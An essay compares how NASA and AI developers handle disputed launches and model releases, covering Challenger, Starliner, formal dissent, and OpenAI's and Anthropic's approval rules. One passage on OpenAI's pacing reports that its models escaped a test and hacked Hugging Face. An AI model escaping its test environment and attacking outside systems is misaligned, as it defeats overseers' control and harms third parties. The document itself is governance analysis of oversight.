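Before a launch, NASA's rules for space flight projects (NPR 7120.5F) call for a flight readiness review, which covers the craft, the people and the procedures, and a launch readiness review, which covers the ground equipment, hardware and software. Senior safety, engineering and medical officials also hold their own review so that they know enough to support or oppose the launch.

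In the 1980s, a space shuttle flight needed approval at four levels. Contractors first certified their own parts in writing. Project managers at NASA's field centres, the programme manager in Houston and an associate administrator of NASA then gave their approval in turn, the last about two weeks before launch. A mission management team took over for the final 48 hours. The certificates were in by then, so managers mostly asked whether anyone had a new problem. On the afternoon before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, they told team members to call if one arose. Until the final poll, silence counted as agreement, as it does under a halt-by-any rule.

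### The night before Challenger

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets because the joint's two rubber O-rings failed to seal it. Morton Thiokol, which had a plant in Utah, made the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening before the launch from testimony. Thiokol's engineers had learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C). Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, thought that the rubber O-rings would be too stiff in the cold to close the joint in time, and compared using them to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest earlier flight, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), gas had blown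 past the first ring and left jet-black grease behind it.

At 8:45 p.m., a teleconference linked Utah, Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch given Lund's advice.

Marshall's managers doubted that temperature explained the damage, because soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had left much more soot, but he had no numbers when they asked for them. Since October, he had been trying to get data on how the rubber recovered its shape. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch condition on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. He thought the condition might force the shuttle to wait until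 April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol therefore had a veto, and NASA was prepared to respect it. The launch could go ahead only if the company changed its mind.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, explained the problem again with photographs and a sketch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then made the decision among themselves. They reasoned that an O-ring could lose three times as much material as on the worst earlier flight and still seal, and that the second ring would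 hold if the first did not.

At about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

The people in Alabama and Florida could not tell what that silence meant. Boisjoly still opposed the launch but felt he had done all he could and accepted that managers had the right to decide. Hardy and William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that they would have taken a different position if they had known how many Thiokol engineers opposed the launch. Reinartz could have found out in a few minutes by asking each engineer by name, as a launch director does in the final poll.

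### Having to prove that a launch is unsafe

The formal rule did not change that night, and every party whose approval NASA needed gave it. However, Thiokol changed its view of how much evidence it needed to withhold approval.

A contractor normally had to show that its part was ready to fly. Lund told the Commission that this time, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and that Thiokol could not. Boisjoly described the same reversal. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible. Even on *Challenger*, five of the six joints of this kind held, so an engineer who predicted that all six would fail would have been wrong.

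The two demands lead to opposite decisions whenever the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the engineers' data are consistent with a 10% chance of disaster. The launch is delayed if they must show that the risk is below one in a thousand, but goes ahead if they must show that the shuttle will probably fail, because they can't show either. Whether either demand is reasonable depends on the stakes. If losing the shuttle and its crew is a thousand times as bad as waiting for a warmer day, waiting is better once the cold adds more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing them.

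Accounts differ on how much pressure NASA applied. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, testified that the company was "directed to reassess all the data" because NASA would not accept its recommendation. Mulloy denied giving that direction, and Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

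Marshall's managers were right to question the data, because that is the purpose of a readiness review, and the correlation with temperature was far from obvious in what they saw. But they mistakenly treated a weak case against launching as a case for launching. Even without an order, a supplier that hears its customer is "appalled" can tell which answer the customer wants.

### What the top of the chain never heard

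McDonald kept arguing in Florida while the others were off the line and again after the call ended. He said that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. NASA's managers told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass on his views in an advisory capacity.

At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz called Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, who was next in the launch decision chain. They told him that heavy seas were keeping ships from the area where the boosters would come down, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered that issue settled at his own level. Lucas, who was outside the launch decision chain, heard the next morning that some people at Thiokol had been worried and that the problem was resolved. He did not tell anyone in the chain.

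Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and Jesse Moore, the associate administrator at the top of the approval chain, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas was sure they would not have launched if they had known. That is easier to say after an accident, but an engineering vice-president's written advice against launching would have been hard to dismiss.

Earlier warnings had stopped at the same level. After a seal failed on a 1985 flight, Marshall placed a constraint on later launches, but Mulloy waived it six times in a row. Neither the constraint nor the waivers reached Aldrich, Moore or Thomas. Marshall also did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never filed the reports that would have gone to Aldrich's office.

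On paper, shuttle launch approval was a hierarchy of the kind Sah and Stiglitz describe. If three independent levels each missed one danger in five, together they would let through less than 1% of dangers. If the upper two knew only what the first chose to tell them, the three could let through 20%. Reinartz confirmed that he had decided not to take the dispute higher, so escalation depended on a manager who had taken a side in it.

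### A second chain of command

In 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. Foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during the launch, and managers had not pursued engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. NASA then created *technical authorities*, who check a project for engineering, safety or health problems and do not report to its manager.

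Technical authorities get their power from the Administrator, who runs NASA, through the chief engineer, the head of safety or the chief medical officer. Their funding does not come from the projects they check, and managers at their own centre sign their performance appraisals. If a decision leaves some risk to safety or to the success of the mission, the relevant technical authorities must formally concur on technical grounds. An authority's direction about its own technical requirements also binds the project unless its manager appeals, according to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a guide to an earlier edition of the rules.

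Other team members can use *formal dissent*. Under NPR 7120.5F, someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a ruling from a higher level of management. If there is time, the dissenter and the other side write a joint account of the facts and their positions; otherwise they present them orally. Management must answer in writing, and a dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal level by level up to the Administrator. A later NASA interim directive also covers technical authority and formal dissent.

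| Question | *Challenger*, 1986 | NPR 7120.5F |
|---|---|---|
| Who can withhold approval? | The contractor and NASA's managers | Also the technical authorities, on safety risks |
| Who can take a dispute higher? | In practice, the project's managers | The dissenter |
| Who must hear of it? | Nobody above the project | Managers at least two levels above the decision |
| Who decides? | Managers at Thiokol and Marshall | Each higher level in turn, ending with the Administrator |
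| Does work wait? | The countdown continued | If possible, but the manager may proceed at risk |

Under the current rule on notice, a formal dissent from Mulloy's decision would have reached Aldrich that night, but somebody would still have had to lodge it. The threshold is high. *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of NASA training slides, says that a dissent "is a big deal!" and that "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" does not count. Boisjoly's objection would easily have qualified, but a vague worry would not. Engineers can take smaller concerns to their managers or to a technical authority, an arrangement that NASA (2023) says is meant to maintain "healthy tension."

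The rule in the last row of the table is the weakest part of the arrangement. If a project manager and a technical authority disagree, they should settle the dispute before the work goes ahead "whenever possible." But a manager who thinks it best for the project may continue during the appeal, after telling the next level up. That makes sense for a design dispute, because engineers can replace a disputed valve later, but not for a launch, which can't be undone if the appeal succeeds. The FDA, by contrast, held off approving eteplirsen while a senior official appealed.

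The requirement that technical authorities concur in safety risks should prevent a manager from launching over their objection. However, the section on technical authority does not specify which provision takes precedence if a manager wants to proceed at risk on a question of safety. An ordinary engineer is in a weaker position, because the procedure does not require work to wait unless a technical authority or a senior manager takes up the engineer's dissent.

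The second chain is also not fully separate. A project's manager must concur in the appointment of its engineering authority, and so has some say over who does the checking. In a 2026 reorganisation, associate administrator Amit Kshatriya also became chief engineer, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization*. NASA described this as a way to strengthen its technical work and keep engineering decisions autonomous. But under NPR 7120.5F, the associate administrator decides whether major programmes move to their next phase. Unless NASA has reassigned that job, Kshatriya now makes those decisions and leads the engineers who check them. However, the divisions that run missions now report to the Administrator instead of Kshatriya, which gives him some distance from them.

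### Starliner and the way home

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024. They expected to stay for one or two weeks. As they approached the station, five of the capsule's thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers got four of the thrusters working again, and Starliner docked.

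NASA then had to decide whether the two astronauts should come home in the same capsule. Ground tests showed that a Teflon part in the thrusters swelled when hot and blocked the fuel. Engineers could not work out how much use the thrusters would tolerate on the way back. Boeing remained confident in the capsule. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety panel, later said that Boeing and NASA's commercial crew programme had signalled that they expected the crew to return on Starliner, while other parts of NASA did not agree. Many staff believed their only task was to make that return possible, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*.

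When rumours of formal dissents circulated in mid-August, NASA officials replied that there was nothing to dissent from because no decision had been made, according to *Whither Starliner?* in The Space Review. Russ DeLoach, the head of safety, said that most people simply wanted more data and that he was trying to combat "organizational silence," even if it slowed things down. On 24 August, NASA's leaders decided to bring the capsule back empty. Officials described the decision as unanimous, but that evidently did not include Boeing, whose programme head told staff it was "not the decision we had hoped for" (Michigan Public, 2024).

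Starliner landed safely two weeks later. Wilmore and Williams had to wait for a SpaceX capsule, which brought them home in March 2025, and two other astronauts lost their seats to make room for them. The safe landing does not show that the decision was a false block, because even with a 5% chance of disaster, the capsule would have landed safely 19 times out of 20. One thruster on the crew module failed on the way down. Officials said at the time that its backup had prevented any loss of performance, but investigators later noted that a crew would have died if the backup had failed too.

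### What the investigators found

NASA published a 312-page investigation of the flight in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* summarises the investigation's account of the meetings, which drew on 66 interviews. Some people felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show it was safe. Lund and Boisjoly had described the same reversal 40 years earlier. Interviewees thought that strong personalities at Boeing and in the crew programme were lobbying for the capsule. One compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill," and another recalled yelling. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* adds that people berated safety engineers on muted microphones.

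In September 2024, the programme's manager, Steve Stich, had called the discussions tense but said there was no yelling or screaming. Several interviewees raised the unprofessional behaviour without being asked, though Stich may not have been in the meetings they described.

The pressure arose because NASA wanted two companies that could carry astronauts, so that it would not depend on SpaceX alone. NASA concluded that it had let this aim influence engineering and operational decisions, particularly during and just after the mission. The investigators also blamed NASA's hands-off management of Boeing and Boeing's weak systems engineering.

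Nobody formally declared the thruster failures a mishap during the flight. Precourt's panel argued that a prompt declaration would have made it much clearer who would decide about the crew's return and how. NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap, partly because its reporting rules were ambiguous, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. Jared Isaacman, by then the Administrator, blamed the delay on worries about the programme's reputation. He also faulted earlier leaders, up to the Administrator at the time, for not stepping in to refocus the dispute on the crew.

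Isaacman promised that no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the causes of the failures and fully qualified the propulsion system. That puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to fly. Astronauts will not board before 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

### Does a separate chain change decisions?

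NASA's decision to bring Starliner back empty is encouraging. The programme that managed the contract wanted the crew to return on it, other parts of NASA resisted, and the agency's leaders chose the more cautious option. Before the Challenger launch in 1986, by contrast, NASA's leaders did not know there was a dispute about whether to launch.

But the technical authorities were only one of several differences between the two cases. *Challenger*'s managers had one evening to decide, whereas Starliner's had eleven weeks, during which the astronauts could live safely on the station. NASA also had another capsule to send, and everyone involved in the Starliner decision knew about *Challenger* and *Columbia*. Because the final decision was unanimous, the case doesn't show what happens when a formal dissenter loses and appeals.

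The decision to launch Starliner with a crew suggests that independent review has limits. Thrusters had failed on both of its earlier flights without a crew, and NASA accepted the risk without resolving the underlying heat problem, The Space Review reports. The rules required technical authorities to concur in such a risk, so presumably they did. Independent funding does not give a reviewer better data, and the investigators found that NASA had never learned enough about the capsule. For 41 months of the five years before the launch, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date, which left little time for a slow investigation. A technical authority can refuse to concur under such pressure, but must be willing to keep refusing for months.

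Outside NASA, there is little evidence that formal dissent changes decisions. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent channels across the US government by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found few public cases in which one had changed a policy or led to serious reconsideration. Some channels only make sure that leaders hear about a disagreement, while others, like NASA's, have to reach a conclusion. Public successes may also be rare because a manager who expects an appeal can fix the problem before anyone files one.

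Critics can object that NASA's arrangement gives dissenters a hearing but no veto. Both chains end with the Administrator, who is responsible for schedules and budgets as well as safety and answers to the President. In the Starliner case, having two providers was an agency-wide goal, so an engineer who appealed to the Administrator would have been asking the person responsible for that goal to put safety ahead of it.

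The usual reply is that somebody must be able to end a dispute. If any engineer's objection were final, a single mistaken objection could permanently ground a spacecraft. Even Boisjoly did not claim such a right. An appeal to the Administrator also requires someone with authority over the whole agency to accept the risk knowingly and in writing. No one in that position was told about the risk to *Challenger*'s seals, so no one in that position accepted it.

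That reply justifies having a final decision-maker, but it does not justify letting a manager proceed before the decision-maker rules. NASA could keep the Administrator's power to overrule a dissenter and still require every launch, landing or other irreversible step to wait for the ruling. The delay need not be long, because the head of a NASA centre can already ask for an urgent dispute to go quickly to the Administrator. Engineers might object just to stall, but they would have to defend their objection to the Administrator within days.

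Astronauts come closest to having a veto. Under NPR 7120.5F, those who will bear a risk to human safety must formally consent to it, though an official spokesperson and their superiors can do so for them. Consent would have done little to protect the crew in 1986 unless someone had told them about the O-rings. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, made this point to Mulloy, saying that after a two-hour argument about whether an airliner's wing might fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

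## AI developers' rules for disputed model releases

At most AI companies, the chief executive or a few senior managers make the final decision on a disputed model release, much as NASA's Administrator does on a disputed launch. The companies write their own rules for these decisions, though some laws now require them to publish their procedures. A company that lets customers use a model on its own servers can later switch it off, but if it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot take back the copies people have made.

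### OpenAI's advisers and its decision-maker

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could, for example, help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. If OpenAI hasn't yet specified those safeguards, it is supposed to halt development.

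Under the written rules, a dangerous model stays unreleased until someone finds that its safeguards are good enough, so it is important who makes that finding.

Staff test the model and report on its abilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or conclude that the safeguards fall short. Its chair makes any final decision the group needs, so it cannot deadlock. The group only advises the chief executive or a designee, who decides whether to release the model and can accept any remaining risk.

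OpenAI's leaders can decide without waiting for the advisory group to take part, because the group does not have the ability to "filibuster" (in the US Senate, to block a vote by prolonging debate). The group's silence therefore neither approves a release nor blocks it. Leaders also appoint the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who objects too often may not be reappointed.

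Without the clause, advisers could block a release by never finishing their review, much as the United States stopped trade appeals by never agreeing to appoint a judge. A deadline for the advisers' response would also have prevented stalling, without letting the executive skip their advice altogether.

The roles may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework because a new model, Astra, was close to the Critical threshold for hacking. The group also depends on the people who test the models. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

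### The committee that can halt a release

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety and Security Committee can review the chief executive's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse those decisions or order a different course of action.

The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have challenged the change. In agreements with them, OpenAI accepted that the committee can require safety measures up to and including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee is part of the foundation's board. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not be a member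 of that board.

This is a strong form of stop authority because the committee needs nobody else's agreement and doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. But the framework does not require the committee's approval before a launch, so a release it never discusses goes ahead. The committee had four members in late 2025. If it decides by majority, as board committees usually do, a two-two split would leave a release in place, just as a tie at FERC lets a utility's new rate stand.

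Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a delay until the company had taken certain precautions. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. No such halt appears to have become public since.

OpenAI has, however, stopped or slowed its own work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, gave two reasons for new safeguards that would affect the pace of that work. One was that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other was early evidence about the hacking ability of its Astra model. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. That September it decided against releasing a version called GPT-6.1 Astra, which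 "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the advisers, the chief executive or the committee insisted on such a decision. Confidentiality may make the committee's power easier to use, since an executive can give way without public embarrassment. It also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the committee has ever stopped a release that the executive wanted.

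OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to satisfy Californian and European rules, adds little about how the company decides on releases and refers readers to the first framework for details. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks for EU purposes, but the document does not explicitly give it the power to block a model.

### Two approvals at Anthropic

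Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires two people to approve, whereas OpenAI requires one. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and no later version appears to have replaced it by early December. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on the company's models. They collect criticism from colleagues, and usually from trusted outsiders, then send the report and the criticism to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or deploy models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

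The policy seems to require both to agree, which makes this a proceed-by-all rule with two approvers. It has no tie-breaker and does not state a default outcome. If the officer refuses, a release presumably has to wait, because the officer's duties include approving deployment decisions. The board could step in, as company boards generally can when executives disagree, but the policy sets no escalation path or deadline for that.

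The officer's ability to keep refusing depends partly on job security. The policy does not specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. A chief executive with the power to replace the officer could use it to end the deadlock. That would be hard to do quietly, since at least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report and would probably notice if the officer left during a dispute.

The reporting schedule creates another gap, because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. But the steps for approving a report and informing the board apply to the periodic reports, so the main written check on a release between reports is the officer's duty to approve it.

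Anthropic requires extra approvals when its case for going ahead depends on comparison with rivals. The company may conclude that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk on the world, but argue that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. If that argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. The extra approvals make sense because a company in a race can nearly always point to a more careless rival. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a "major" role. The chief executive and the officer approve the report first, so they could avoid the extra approvals by basing the case on something else.

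### When outsiders must review the risks

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when the published version of a Risk Report is *significantly redacted* and the report covers a *highly capable* model. A version is significantly redacted if it leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge whether the conclusions were right. A model is highly capable if it has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. It crosses that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped to roughly double the normal pace of progress.

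The chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, and the other three can't overrule that declaration. The other condition has no such protection, because a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it is.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A document dated a day earlier on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, stated that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns the company's overall progress and the second a single model. But the review requirement depends on a model crossing the threshold, so on a strict reading Anthropic could have met its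 threshold without having to commission a review.

According to Anthropic's record of changes (2026), the trust has been able to request an outside review since April 2026, whether or not a report meets the two conditions, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers requires the trust's approval.

An outside evaluator, the non-profit METR, has already examined one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers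 can check only part of the reasoning.

When a review is required, the chief executive and the officer may approve the report before the reviewers comment on it. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, which would make the review more useful when they must approve. Reviewers can embarrass the company but cannot block a release. The same is true of the outside evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and, under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, at OpenAI.

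### What other developers publish

The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta published in 2025 give less detail about disputes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows the release of a model with dangerous abilities only if a corporate governance body judges the case for its safety adequate. An earlier edition gave examples of such bodies, including an internal AGI Safety Council, but did not explain how they vote or who can overrule them.

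Microsoft's framework leaves the final decision to the executives who run its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Staff must argue that precautions have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft promises to pause if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, a leadership team can approve a model, require more precautions or ask for more testing.

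These frameworks all require some form of approval, so formally a risky release should not go ahead if an approver hasn't answered. None of them gives a safety reviewer a veto that senior managers cannot overrule. Anthropic's framework is unusual in naming a second person who must approve, and OpenAI's in having a committee that can halt releases. OpenAI has promised two states that the committee will have this power.

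### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve new models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had approved it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in June 2024. He said that when the board found out, it did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that small trials had included results from an early version of the model. It also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand, though the board approved them afterwards. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, one of the company's independent directors first heard about the test from an employee, just after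 an OpenAI board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

The rule was proceed-by-all, so the missing approval should have stopped the test. But Microsoft already had the model, so nothing prevented its engineers from running the test. Crews in a missile field after 1977, by contrast, could not launch without a code that came with the order. After the test, the board could only approve it late or punish a partner that was paying for much of OpenAI's computing. Approving it late also taught both companies that going ahead without permission had no serious consequences.

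OpenAI's second framework lists multi-party approval among the controls on access to unreleased models' weights, so that one person cannot take them alone. A company could protect releases in the same way, with a technical lock that opens only after the required reviewers have signed. The published frameworks describe no such lock. It would prevent an accidental or unauthorised release, but not one by executives with the authority to open it.

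### An objection on launch day

Suppose a company plans to release a model on a Tuesday. The safety staff think the model's protections against hacking are too easy to get round, the chief executive disagrees, and the board doesn't meet until Thursday.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would recommend a delay, but the chief executive could reject it and release the model. If the group had not finished its review, the chief executive could act without it. On Thursday the committee could order OpenAI to withdraw the model or add protections, but by then people would have had two days to use it for hacking.

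At Anthropic, the release goes ahead if the Responsible Scaling Officer agrees with the chief executive, and the board hears about it afterwards. If the officer sides with the staff, the release should wait, and nobody has a written duty to settle the dispute. The table shows how changes to the scenario affect the outcome.

| What is different on Tuesday | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Only junior staff object | The model goes out | The model goes out |
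| The most senior safety official also refuses | The model goes out, because the advisory group's chair can only recommend | The model waits, with no set way to end the deadlock |
| The case for release rests largely on rivals' risks | The chief executive still decides, subject to conditions on weakening safeguards | The report needs the approval of the board and the trust |
| A director wants to stop the release | The model goes out unless the board or its committee acts in time | The model goes out unless the board acts in time |

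Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI can report a breach of the rules, and Anthropic promises to tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. But a chief executive who weighs the evidence and accepts the risk has not broken OpenAI's rules, so staff there have no violation to report. NASA's engineers can appeal a technical judgment, but neither company's document gives staff a way to do so.

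A short wait for the board could be worthwhile even if most objections were mistaken. Suppose the board stops 80% of the dangerous releases and 10% of the safe ones it reviews, but has only a 50% chance of meeting before the launch date. If disputed models are released unless the board stops them, 60% of the dangerous ones go ahead, which is the half the board never reviews plus a fifth of the rest. If disputed models must wait for the board, only 20% of the dangerous ones go ahead, but the rule also blocks another 5% of safe releases and delays 45% of them.

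Suppose also that one disputed release in ten is dangerous, that its harm occurs before anyone can withdraw the model, and that a delay removes 5% of the benefit of a safe release. Waiting is then better if a dangerous release does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a safe one does good. If every delay removed the whole benefit, this threshold would be about 11. If only one disputed release in a hundred is dangerous, the two thresholds rise to about 18 and 124. For most models, a release that killed thousands of people would probably do enough harm to exceed all four thresholds.

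### Who should have to act?

Critics of these arrangements can argue that the strongest safety powers block a release only if somebody uses them in time, while the release itself needs approval only from people who want to sell the product. If a director is absent, a committee is split or a review is unfinished, the executive can still proceed. The promise not to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards doesn't change that if the same executive judges whether the safeguards are adequate.

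The history of Anthropic's policy also supports the critics. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, it replaced that commitment with a promise to delay if it has either clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors in developing a highly capable model, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. It therefore has no firm commitment to stop when it does not know what its competitors are doing.

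Anthropic reasons that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, and that if one company paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a general halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits. He also thinks a leading company can influence others to adopt better practices, and describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them.

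Under a related exception, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Developers that all followed this last condition could not undercut one another, so their standards would fall only towards those of a company that had not adopted it. But one careless developer could still lead all the others to loosen their safeguards. This resembles the problem that Bostrom and colleagues describe, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone.

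These arguments support releasing some risky models, but they give less support to releasing one before the board has met. A developer that fears losing a race by months can usually wait two days, and directors can meet by video within hours if a dispute is urgent. Companies have better reasons not to put every release before the board. OpenAI says it now releases improved models more often than ever, and part-time directors would soon approve routine updates without reading much about them. Directors also know less about a model than the people who tested it.

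A narrower rule would avoid most of that burden. Routine releases could go ahead on the executive's approval. If the advisory group or the Responsible Scaling Officer opposed a release, it would wait for a vote of the board's safety committee. Objectors would have to defend their position before the directors within days, which would discourage stalling, as it would at NASA. The rule would not help if the chief executive chose the people who could trigger it and appointed only those who rarely objected.

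### Anthropic's training delay

The companies can reply to their critics that their leaders sometimes delay releases. In a conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had a real commercial cost.

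On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of *pretraining* for its next frontier Claude model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of data. The company wanted at least six more weeks to protect its model weights and improve *alignment*, the match between a model's behaviour and what people intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

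Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that Anthropic had joined the stock market 11 days before the announcement, after raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. Its shares still rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise suggests that a chief executive can announce a delay of several weeks without alarming investors, but a single day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else.

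Stopping before training also has practical advantages. The company has not yet used the computing time, no customers depend on the model, and there are no weights to steal. A safety team that objects the day before a release has to persuade the company to hold back a model it has already put money and work into.

Anthropic also decides when the delay ends. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It set no public test for its security or alignment, so outsiders can't tell in advance how much progress would be enough. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. The wait gives staff time to find problems, but it does more than that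 only if work then needs explicit approval instead of starting automatically on the fifteenth day.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that an earlier round of temporary slowdowns that September was a good first step. But he said the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." His complaint also applies to the November delay, which Anthropic's policy did not clearly require, although the company had stated since April that it was free to pause whenever it thought best.

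When the chief executive wants a delay, the delay doesn't show whether anyone else could have imposed it. A harder case would arise in January if the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for another month and Amodei wanted to begin. The policy gives both of them a say over development plans but has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them.

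## Government approval of AI models and missed deadlines

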